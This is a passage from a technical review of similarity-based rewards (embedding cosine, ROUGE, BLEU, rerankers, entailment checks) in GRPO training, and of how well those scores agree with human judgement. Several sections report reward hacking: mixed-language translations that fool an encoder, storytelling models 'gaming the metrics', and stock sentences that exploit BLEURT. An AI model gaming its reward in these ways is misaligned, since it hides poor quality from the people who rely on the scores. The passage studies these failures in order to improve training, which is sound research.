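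Frias attributes this to the way people edit. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In the audit's texts, a reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original and a full restatement about 6%. When the test didn't control for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the two strongest encoders ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, while the audited program's own encoder stayed near chance. The audit is small, with ten pairs per condition, one annotator and model-generated texts, but it suggests that good encoders do detect a reversal and that differences in wording often affect the embedding more.

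Answers within a GRPO group are often phrased alike, and a strong encoder may then rank them sensibly. But if one answer nearly copies the reference with one detail wrong, and another is correct but worded differently, the near-copy will probably still score higher. A fixed threshold does not help much. Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. At its default cosine threshold of 0.8, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

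### Scores in a narrow band

Embedding scores also tend to fall within a narrow range. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that theirs covered a much smaller interval. They offered an optional correction that subtracts a baseline *b*, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and divides the result by 1 − *b*. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a training reward and corrected for it by subtracting each answer's similarity to an average embedding.

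Crowded scores produce the near-ties that GRPO stretches into full-sized updates. Suppose four sampled answers have cosines of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 with the reference. Their mean is 0.885 and their standard deviation about 0.011, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages. In general, if every reward *r* in a group becomes *λr* + *β* with a positive *λ*, then

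$$A' = \frac{(\lambda r + \beta) - (\lambda \mu + \beta)}{\lambda \sigma} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} = A$$

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of GRPO for recommendation systems, states this result and adds that the squared advantages sum to the same total in every group whose rewards are not all equal. If one of eight answers scores 0.01 above seven tied ones, it gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as one correct answer among seven wrong ones. The small constant that some implementations add to the denominator hardly changes this, since a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages in the four-answer example by less than 1%.

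Stretching the gaps is useful if the encoder ranks the four answers correctly, but it can do harm if the gaps come from noise. An encoder gives the same text the same score every time, so "noise" here means variation unrelated to quality, such as the choice of a synonym or which good answer someone happened to store as the reference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise and concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results with noisy, finely graded rewards and made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a GRPO update that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If the noise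 stays fixed and the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth, the bound on the squared error becomes a hundred times larger.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by that of the whole training batch. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.10, the four advantages shrink to +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Their order stays the same, so a negated answer that scored highest would still receive the largest advantage, but the mistake would harm training less.

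### A threshold and a wider scale

Other researchers have changed the reward itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their reward for an answer with cosine *s* is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

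where *τ* is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after a short round of imitation training. The purpose is to stop reinforcement learning from amplifying noise among poor answers. The formula also spreads the remaining scores over the range from 0 to 1, which looks like a cure for crowding.

Under GRPO, this rescaling changes the advantages only if some cosines fall below the threshold *τ*. With *τ* = 0.8, the cosines 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 become 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. This is a linear change, so the advantages are still ±1.34 and ±0.45. BERTScore's baseline correction is also linear and cancels in the same way. With *τ* = 0.885, the lower two answers both get zero, and the four advantages become +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The reward no longer distinguishes between the two weakest answers, but it reinforces the best answer more strongly than before. If all four cosines fall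 below the threshold, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Rescaling matters once the reward has a second part. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that their multilingual encoder could give high scores to answers that mixed Tibetan and Chinese, a form of reward hacking that rewarding closeness in meaning cannot prevent. They added a script check, worth 1 if the answer stayed in one language and 0 if it did not, and gave similarity a weight of 1.5. If every answer in a group passes the check, it adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out when the rewards are compared. If only some pass, the scale of the similarity score determines how much similarity counts relative to the check. A difference of 0.03 in cosine similarity changes the reward by 0.045 before rescaling and by 0.225 after rescaling with *τ* = 0.8.

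Training raised the average similarity of translations from 0.56 to 0.72 and BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45. The researchers had adapted this encoder with pairs of matching Chinese and Tibetan sentences, and crowding may affect it less than others, since both similarity averages are well below 0.9. If *τ* was near 0.56, many early answers would have fallen below it, and the threshold would have affected a good share of the groups.

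A model trained only to imitate the full training data did better on translation than the reward-trained model. Its BLEU was 0.60, and an LLM judge preferred its translations in 59.2% of comparisons, against 33.5% for the reward-trained model. On headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, the judge preferred the reward-trained model by 51.2% to 35.1%, although its ROUGE-L was lower. The reward-trained model also kept more of its general ability after translation training, scoring 47.0 on a Chinese reading test against 41.8 for the imitation-trained model.

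The researchers compared several rewards on the translation task:

| Reward | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding and language check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.23 |

The first row has an advantage because its reward optimises the same quality that the evaluation measures. The drop in the last row is too large for this advantage to explain, and it shows how much the language check contributed. No run removes the threshold, so the study gives no direct evidence for that part of the formula.

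### Adding entailment and entities

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, combined cosine similarity with two checks aimed at wrong facts. One uses a natural language inference model, a network that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, and applies it in both directions. The other extracts entities, such as names and dates, from both texts and computes an F1 score for the overlap. The combined score is

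$$S = \alpha S_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\big[\beta S_{\text{fact}} + (1-\beta) S_{\text{ent}}\big]$$

With the paper's values of 0.6 for *α* and 0.7 for *β*, similarity has a weight of 0.60, the inference check 0.28 and entities 0.12. The reward is +1 if *S* exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training.

In principle, the inference check catches negation and antonyms. If a contradiction scores 0, "Administer the study drug" gets 0.6 × 0.96 from similarity and at most 0.12 from entities, for a total of up to 0.696, just under the lower threshold. Any answer that scores 0 on inference gets at most 0.72, so it fails once the threshold reaches 0.8. The entity check has too little weight to do the same. An answer with every entity wrong can still score 0.88, so a changed name or number can pass if the inference model misses it.

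Converting the combined score to +1 or −1 deals with crowded cosines by giving every score on the same side of the threshold the same reward. If the four answers with cosines from 0.90 to 0.87 all get full marks on the other two checks, their combined scores run from 0.94 to 0.92, and all four pass. Near-ties still matter at the threshold, where 0.801 and 0.799 get opposite rewards. As with other all-or-nothing rewards, groups also stall when every answer gets the same reward. To avoid this early in training, Yan and colleagues gave the model the beginning of the reference answer and asked it only for the rest, then gradually shortened the part they supplied.

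The tests covered image captions, geometry questions and chest X-ray reports. On the X-ray reports, the reward alone raised BLEU-1 (BLEU on single words) only from 0.116 to 0.118. Adding the training schedule, which uses the partial answers and gives difficult questions extra weight, raised it to 0.334. On captions, the reward alone raised CIDEr, a caption score that gives rare phrases more weight, from 0.23 to 0.32, and the full method raised it to 0.98. Most of the gain on both tasks therefore came from the training schedule.

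All the scores for these tasks compare outputs with references, and the researchers used the same scores to choose *α* and *β*. They did not measure how often the reward detects a negated or otherwise false answer. Frias tried replacing the cosine check with an inference model. It ranked faithful and altered instructions correctly 83% of the time on one set of texts but 53% of the time, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session. Both sets were small, and a different inference model might do better.

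### Scoring with a reranker

A reranker is a network that search engines use to reorder documents by their relevance to a query. It usually processes the two texts together, whereas a sentence encoder compresses each one separately before they are compared. This could make it easier to detect swapped roles or a misplaced "not". But relevance is a looser standard than agreement, since a document can contradict a query and still be highly relevant to it.

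Zeng and colleagues included a reranker's score in their reward for medical answers, with the reference as the query and the model's answer as the document. They wanted to reward answers similar in meaning to the reference even when they have little character-level ROUGE-L overlap with it. They always combined the reranker's score with their other rewards and also used it for evaluation, so its separate contribution is unknown.

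Their results also show that reranker scores can cluster in a narrow range. On a set of urology questions, the GRPO-trained model averaged 0.976 on the reranker score, and the best of eight samples averaged 0.987. The ROUGE-L averages were 0.312 and 0.344, a gap about three times as large. GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards, so a component that barely varies within a group has little influence on the ranking. With equal weights, ROUGE-L would probably have influenced the ranking more than the reranker, which was meant to make up for ROUGE-L's weaknesses.

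On a broader set of medical dialogues, the researchers compared ordinary GRPO with two variants, one that only reinforced above-average answers and one that only suppressed below-average ones. The reranker scored the suppression-only model highest (0.792) and the reinforcement-only model lowest (0.688). An LLM judge, which graded reasoning and clinical credibility, reversed the order of all three, giving the reinforcement-only model 0.783 and the suppression-only model 0.544.

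## How well the scores agree with human judgement

The reranker and the LLM judge rank Zeng and colleagues' three medical models in opposite orders, and neither ranking shows which order doctors would choose. To find out whether an automatic score tracks quality, researchers collect ratings or choices from people and compare them with the score. The results depend a good deal on which measure they use and which answers they compare.

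### Measuring agreement answer by answer

Researchers often measure agreement by correlating the automatic scores of a set of answers with people's ratings of them. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. In the example about the cup and the sink, a person graded four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. Those grades have a correlation of 0.58 with exact match and 0.32 with the share of reference words.

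This number has a direct meaning in GRPO. Let $A_i$ be the advantages that the automatic score produces for a group of *G* answers, and $H_i$ those that the person's grades would produce. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation within the group is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i H_i$$

If the automatic scores for a group of answers to one question correlate perfectly with a person's grades (*r* = 1), they give each answer the same advantage as the person's grades would. At *r* = 0, the advantages have no linear relation to the person's view of quality. Most studies, however, pool answers to many questions before computing a correlation. Scores and ratings may then rise together merely because some questions are easier than others. That agreement doesn't help GRPO, because GRPO subtracts each group's mean score.

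*RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade generated robot videos, uses Pearson's correlation as its main measure. It also reports the share of scores that exactly match the human rating and the mean squared difference between score and rating. The squared difference shows when a judge always scores one point too high. This error is harmless in a GRPO reward because the extra point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

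Pairwise agreement requires neither pooling nor a scale. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and researchers count how often the chosen answer also has the higher automatic score. The sink example has four pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Scoring by the share of reference words orders three of them correctly, an agreement of 75%. The pair it gets wrong is the correct paraphrase and "He puts it in the bin". Pairwise agreement ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it can be fairly high even when the correlation is low, as it is here.

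When scores and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, a standard formula connects agreement *a* with the correlation *ρ*:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An agreement of 57% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, 65% to 0.45, 74% to 0.68 and 80% to 0.81. Real scores fit the assumption only roughly, so the conversion is a rough guide to the percentages below.

An agreement percentage is also hard to interpret without reference points. Random guessing gives 50%. Always choosing the longer answer often does better, because people tend to prefer longer answers, and a score that cannot beat this rule may measure little more than length. Two people who judge the same pair often disagree, so no score can be expected to match an individual's choices every time.

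### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking answers

Researchers who want to compare whole systems average each system's scores over many questions and check whether the averages follow people's average ratings. A score can do well on this test and badly on single answers. Suppose one system's answers are truly better than another's by *d*, and each automatic score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. With *n* answers from each system, the better system gets the higher average with probability

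$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *d* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.15. With one answer each, the better one scores higher 59% of the time. With 25 answers the figure is 88%, and with 100 it is 99%. The same metric is therefore close to useless for choosing between two answers and close to perfect for choosing between two systems.

Averaging scores over many answers removes only the errors that vary from answer to answer. If a score is biased towards long answers and one system writes longer ones, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

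### Paragraph-length answers, 2021 to 2023

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports a wrong ranking of this kind. The benchmark's questions and reference answers came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in about a paragraph. It graded systems by their highest ROUGE-L against any of a question's references, which averaged about 12. The researchers built a system that topped the public leaderboard, then scored some text that did not answer the questions.

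| What was scored | ROUGE-L on validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 |

On the separate test questions, the copied question scored 16.9, just below BART + DPR at 17.4 but still above RAG. For a question about shielding electronics, an unrelated reply about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, higher than a human answer at 18.6.

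The researchers then showed volunteers their system's answer beside the longest human one. The volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and called the rest ties. ROUGE-L had scored the system's answers higher. Length explains some of this disagreement, since cutting the system's answers short lowered their ROUGE-L. The human answers may also have scored low partly because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may deliberately add something different. The volunteers were mostly computer science graduate students who often didn't know the topic, but that is unlikely to explain such a large margin. The systems in the table are long out of date, but copying the question five times doesn't require a model.

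Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, examined pairs of answers rather than whole systems. They used human choices from Krishna and colleagues' study and from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system whose answers crowdworkers had compared. They also hired experts in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The table shows how often each rule picked the answer that people preferred.

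| Source of the pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Longer answer | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 53% | 57% | 52% | 73% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 53% | 51% | 57% | 73% |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 43% | 46% | 61% | – |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 52% | 61% | 48% | – |

ROUGE was less accurate than the length rule in three of the five rows. In the fourth row it was less accurate than random guessing, although always choosing the human answer would have been right 81% of the time. BERTScore's one fairly good result was 61% on pairs of model answers, and it was less accurate on the larger WebGPT set. The two scores choose the same answer on only 63% of pairs, so switching between them changes many of the choices without reliably improving them.

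Word matching only partly explains why the scores disagree with human judgement. Researchers had already begun to train metrics on human judgements of answers, and in 2020 Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues released MOCHA, a data set for training and testing such metrics on reading comprehension. Xu and colleagues trained two metrics on the WebGPT preferences, and the better one on the experts' pairs agreed with the experts 69% of the time, one point above the length rule. People weighed several qualities at once, and they weighed them differently. In 50 written justifications from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and WebGPT's crowdworkers 20 times. One expert preferred a model's answer about baldness to a person's because the model gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the person gave only one theory. A similarity reward can credit the extra cause only if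 the reference mentions it.

Narrower judgements, such as whether an answer is factually accurate, were easier to automate. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, agreed with people's judgements of factual accuracy on 69% of the WebGPT pairs, compared with 46% for ROUGE. It requires reliable source documents.

*LFQA-E* (2024) argues that this test may have been unfair to the metrics, because the experts judged without a reference while ROUGE and BERTScore had to compare each answer with one. It collected references that experts had checked, based its human judgements on them and tested 17 metrics, but it still describes automatic metrics as failing at the task. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) asked people to rate 2,079 model answers for correctness and informativeness, and found that answer style, answer length and question category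 all biased the automatic scores. Evaluating answers in finer detail reduced the bias for some metrics.

### Two samples from one model

None of those pairs quite matches what GRPO compares, which is several samples from one policy. The closest match is a set of measurements by Stiennon and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts. They took both summaries in each pair from the same model at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, so that differences between models would not affect the result. The references were the posters' own summaries. The percentages show agreement with a single labeller.

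| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Second labeller | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained by imitation | 57.7% | 54.4% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B, trained by imitation | 56.9% | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B, after training on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| 6.7B, trained by imitation on news articles | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

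On Reddit summaries written by imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with human judgement in about 57% of comparisons. That makes it a weak but not worthless training signal, because it is right more often than wrong. On summaries from models trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to chance.

The labellers also agreed less with each other on those better summaries, so one might suspect that the pairs had simply become too close to call. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that one summary in each pair is truly better, that every labeller identifies it with probability *p*, and that a metric does so with probability *m*, all independently. Two labellers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the metric agrees with one labeller with probability $mp + (1-m)(1-p)$. Solving these gives

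$$2m - 1 = \frac{2a_m - 1}{\sqrt{2a_\ell - 1}}$$

where $a_m$ is the metric's agreement with a labeller and $a_\ell$ the agreement between labellers. For the 6.7B imitation-trained model on Reddit posts, ROUGE's accuracy comes out at 61% and the reward model's at 81%. After training on human feedback, the figures are 50% and 77%. Noisier labels could therefore explain most of the reward model's apparent decline, but they do not rescue ROUGE. The estimate for the trained model is loose, because the labellers' agreement of 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points, and the reward model learned from labellers' choices and may share their biases.

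Stiennon and colleagues also compared the scores with the combined verdict of several labellers, which should contain less noise. ROUGE agreed with that verdict in 75% of the news pairs, compared with 55.2% for individual labellers. For the feedback-trained model, it agreed in only 35%. The samples were small, with standard errors of about 7 and 11 points, so neither figure deserves much weight, but they suggest that single labels can understate how well ROUGE tracks human judgement on news.

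It is less clear why agreement should fall as the model improves. A weak model's summaries often miss the point of a post, and those that do will usually share fewer words with the reference. Once nearly every summary covers the main points, the remaining differences may lie in precision and phrasing, where a single reference is a poor guide. People preferred the summaries from the human-feedback models, although these models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation-trained models at temperature 0.

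### BLEU with strong references

The most favourable evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested BLEU before using it as a reward in training. They took 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. They kept the 889 pairs for which all nine models that wrote reference answers had produced a valid reply. These models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is very small, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

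| Rule for choosing the better answer | Agreement with the user's vote |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

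The paper gives a lower figure for the large reward model in its introduction than in its results, so BLEU with five references is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the wider gap is only modest evidence that the reward model is better. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when Claude wrote the reference. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after rescaling both to match, did better than either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

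The experiment doesn't show how much of the 74.2% is due to the number of references, because each larger set also added a different writer. The set of two references came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, the third reference came from o4-mini and the fourth from Claude. Claude's reference alone had already given more than 72%, so the extra references may have added only a couple of points to what one good reference achieved.

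In a wider sample of 18,219 pairs, with references written by Claude, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The researchers suspect this is because equal expressions can be written in different notation and because their tokenizer may handle equations badly.

Length accounts for some of BLEU's success. The brevity penalty lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference, and Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the answers. Suppose two answers have 150 and 250 tokens and the reference has 320. The penalty multiplies their scores by 0.32 and 0.76, so with equal word matches the longer answer would score more than twice as high. People preferred the longer answer in 65.1% of the pairs, so the penalty will often have favoured the answer they preferred. Length can't be the whole explanation, since BLEU did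 9.1 points better than picking the longer answer, and neither the brevity penalty nor the word matches reached high agreement alone.

The scores tend to agree less with human judgement when the reference is much longer than the answers. Across reference models, the correlation between agreement and the difference in length was −0.78. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers. One explanation is that a longer reference gives the longer answer a greater advantage. If the reference in the example had 900 tokens, that advantage would grow to 11 to one, and few differences in wording could outweigh it. Chang and colleagues offer another explanation, that long references add so many unmatched word sequences that they obscure the informative matches.

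### Why the results differ

ROUGE agreed with people's individual choices 43% to 58% of the time in the older studies, and BLEU did so 74% of the time in this one. Both results can be right, because the studies applied the scores to very different material, most clearly in the references. Xu and colleagues used Reddit replies as references, and their experts preferred GPT-3's answers to highly upvoted human ones 61.8% of the time. Resemblance to a reference is weak evidence of quality when the reference is no better than the answers being scored. When Chang and colleagues changed only the writer of the reference, agreement ranged from 60.9% to over 72%. With references from the weakest writer, BLEU also did worse than the length rule.

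Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared, because the same metric picks the better answer more often when the two answers are further apart in quality. In the earlier calculation, the scores led to the right choice 59% of the time when the true gap was 0.05. With a gap of 0.20 and the same error in the scores, the figure is 83%. Chang and colleagues discarded every pair that the voter had called a tie, which leaves the clearer cases. Arena votes also generally compare answers from different models, which can differ widely in quality.

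Some differences between two models may also never appear between two samples from one policy. In one Arena prompt, the user asked for a JSON object stating whether a piece of financial advice was fraudulent. The JSON answer had a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100, and the plain prose answer scored 2.7. If a policy always follows such instructions, every sample in its group gets the same credit for the format, so the credit cancels and the BLEU ranking depends on finer differences. Chang and colleagues trained base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. These models are less consistent, so a group of their samples may still contain the large, visible differences that BLEU detects well.

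For a GRPO reward, the 74.2% is therefore better treated as a favourable case than as an expected value. An experiment combining Stiennon and colleagues' pairs with Chang and colleagues' references would settle the matter, but neither study ran it. It is also uncertain whether higher agreement produces a better-trained model. Across five reference writers, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with voters and the trained model's benchmark results. They call this moderately strong, but with five points it could easily be chance. None of these comparisons includes answers from 2026 models, and agreement fell to 49.9% on Stiennon and colleagues' best model, so the older percentages may not carry over.

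### Answers about video

*WildQA* (2022), a set of free-form questions about videos, used ROUGE F1 to compare people's answers with those of several models. The people scored higher, most clearly on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, so ROUGE ranked whole systems in the expected order. This reverses the result on Reddit, perhaps because a video limits what a good answer can mention. The people's ROUGE-2 scores were still low. They tended to use the same word for an object in the video but expressed their ideas about it in different ways, so single words still matched but word pairs often didn't. *EVA*'s reward averages the three ROUGE scores, so a third of its nominal weight goes to ROUGE-2, the score that suits natural human answers least.

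The same experiment shows that a ROUGE score reveals little about where an answer came from. Models given visual features scored no higher on ROUGE than a text-only version. The paper suggests that the models may have struggled to attend to the right part of the video.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VideoJudge* that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore miss the fine distinctions people make when judging video answers. They trained judge models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that receive both the video and the answer. On three of four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed general-purpose video models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Language models that judged from text alone did worse than models that also received the video, so the researchers conclude that a judge of video answers needs the video. Long written reasoning before the verdict did not help.

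A similarity reward compares an answer with the reference text without using the video, and the reference usually gives only one of the many facts on screen. If the reference is "He puts it in the sink", the answers "He puts it in the sink with his left hand" and "He puts it in the sink with his right hand" get identical ROUGE and BLEU scores, even though a person who watches the clip can tell which is wrong.

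## What models learn when trained on these scores

These agreement figures describe existing answers, but training changes the answers a model gives. A score that is higher for the better of two answers slightly more often than not could slowly improve a model. It could also teach the model whatever earns worse answers a higher score. Researchers have seen both outcomes, sometimes with the same score.

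### Summaries, stories and translations before GRPO

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared training a model to summarise news articles by imitating reference summaries, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and by a mixture of the two. Evaluators rated summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for relevance and readability, without knowing which model had produced them. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but produced the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was short, cut-off sentences towards the end.

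The ROUGE formula may explain this, because added text can raise an F1 score even when most of its words don't match the reference. If a summary scores 0.4, adding a fragment raises the score when more than one in five of the fragment's words are new matches. Completing the sentence doesn't raise the score further unless the remaining words match too. The mixed training removed this fault, produced the highest ratings on both scales, and still beat imitation on ROUGE. The imitation term keeps the model close to sentences that people write, much as the KL penalty in GRPO keeps a model close to its starting point.

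Other researchers kept the overlap score and added a check for what it misses. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) added an entailment check to the reward to address captions that share phrases with the reference but contradict it. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) did the same for news summaries. In that study, training on ROUGE-L alone raised every automatic metric, and replacing it with two rewards, an entailment check and a version of ROUGE that accounts for salient words, raised them further. People found the summaries from the model trained on both rewards more relevant and readable than those from an earlier system trained by imitation. They did not compare it with the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so their ratings don't show what the new rewards contributed.

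*No Metrics Are Perfect* (2018) studied visual storytelling, in which a model writes a short story about a series of photographs. The researchers concluded that a model trained on an automatic score was "gaming the metrics". They replaced the score with a reward model that learned from human stories while the storytelling model trained on its rewards.

Learned rewards also did well in summarisation. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, people rated models trained on a learned reward significantly higher than the best existing systems. Stiennon and colleagues also found that people preferred summaries optimised for their reward model to those optimised for ROUGE. This ranks ROUGE below a learned reward, but it doesn't show that training on ROUGE makes a model worse than it was before.

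Models can also exploit learned metrics such as BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) examined such metrics with minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation model to lower its expected error under a chosen metric. Training with BLEURT led to stock sentences that score well as translations of unrelated texts. GRPO would offer limited protection. Such a sentence would earn no advantage once every sample in a group contained it, but while it was still rare, it would outscore ordinary translations and spread.

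### A tuned model trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore

Li and colleagues compared four rewards by using GRPO to train a separate copy of the same model on each. They did this with the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which were already tuned to follow instructions. The rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a 3-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference, and PrefBERT, a small network trained to predict quality ratings. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"; Alpaca, a set of instructions answered by an older OpenAI model; and LongForm, which pairs existing documents with generated instructions.

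GPT-4 was shown the reference answer and rated each test answer from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers from the 3B models, without seeing the models' names. The percentages are the share of answers that received a 4 or 5, and the last two columns give results for the 3B models.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | Words per answer | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
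| None (start) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 | 4.7% |
| Imitation of references | 14.6% | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 | 8.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 | 4.3% |
| Reward model | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 | 4.2% |

When judged by GPT-4, both models got worse with either similarity reward, and the smaller model lost most of its ability to write good answers. The test set has more than 3,300 prompts, so the sampling error on each percentage is below one point. But the paper gives only one result per reward, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

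The 1.5B model fell furthest on the Reddit questions, where its share of good answers dropped from 49.2% to 5.7% with ROUGE-L and 0.9% with BERTScore. On Alpaca, the share fell from 47.4% to about 18% with either reward. Li and colleagues partly attribute the poor results of imitation to the Reddit replies, which are casual and sometimes wrong. The similarity rewards compared the model's answers with the same replies, so they probably also pushed it towards casual and sometimes wrong answers.

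One prompt printed in the paper asked the model to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics. The ROUGE-L model defined each term in a sentence without categorising any, and the BERTScore model did much the same. Li and colleagues call these answers generic, but the reference answer they print, from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, also only defines the terms. All three answers begin by calling machine learning "a subset of artificial intelligence". Rewarding similarity to such a reference does not train the model to categorise.

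### Why the people and GPT-4 disagree

Human raters scored the ROUGE-L and BERTScore models slightly above their starting point, whereas GPT-4 had scored them below it. The improvement could be due to chance, because with 150 prompts each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the gain. The sample may also have been smaller, since the reported 37.80%, 41.46% and 13.41% match 31, 34 and 11 answers out of 82. If so, the BERTScore model gave only three more good answers than the starting model.

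The paper's separate human ratings for the three data sets average 41.7% for the starting model, 41.3% for ROUGE-L and 42.5% for BERTScore, so the gain almost disappears. This table seems to contain an error, since PrefBERT's overall figure of 51.0% is lower than its figure on any of the three sets (60%, 55% and 55%).

The raters also ranked the seven models' answers to each prompt, and the advantage of the similarity rewards is clearer in these rankings. The paper converts the rankings into win rates that add up to 100%. The starting model received 12.6%, BERTScore 16.4%, ROUGE-L 17.1% and PrefBERT 17.4%. ROUGE-L and PrefBERT are nearly equal on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that annotators strongly preferred PrefBERT.

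GPT-4's tendency to rate long answers higher may explain part of its disagreement with the human raters. Among the six 3B models in the table, those with longer answers nearly always got higher ratings from GPT-4. The disagreement was greatest for the model trained on the reward model, which gave the longest answers. GPT-4 rated it highest and people rated it second lowest. But the ROUGE-L model's answers were only 12 words shorter than the starting model's, too small a difference to account for a fall of 12.5 points. Their repetition had nearly doubled, which might account for more of the fall, although the human raters were given the same criteria and the same instruction to penalise repetition.

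For BERTScore, chance could explain the whole disagreement, because the drop in GPT-4's scores was only 5.3 points and the human sample was small. Chance is a less likely explanation for ROUGE-L. People rated none of the 1.5B models, so only GPT-4's scores show the much larger fall there. That fall is probably real, because GPT-4 and the human raters gave the imitation-trained 3B model almost the same low score, and GPT-4 scored the similarity-trained 1.5B models even lower.

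### Nearly flat reward curves

During training, the 3B model's average reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore. Li and colleagues interpret this as limited improvement and suggest the training signal was too weak.

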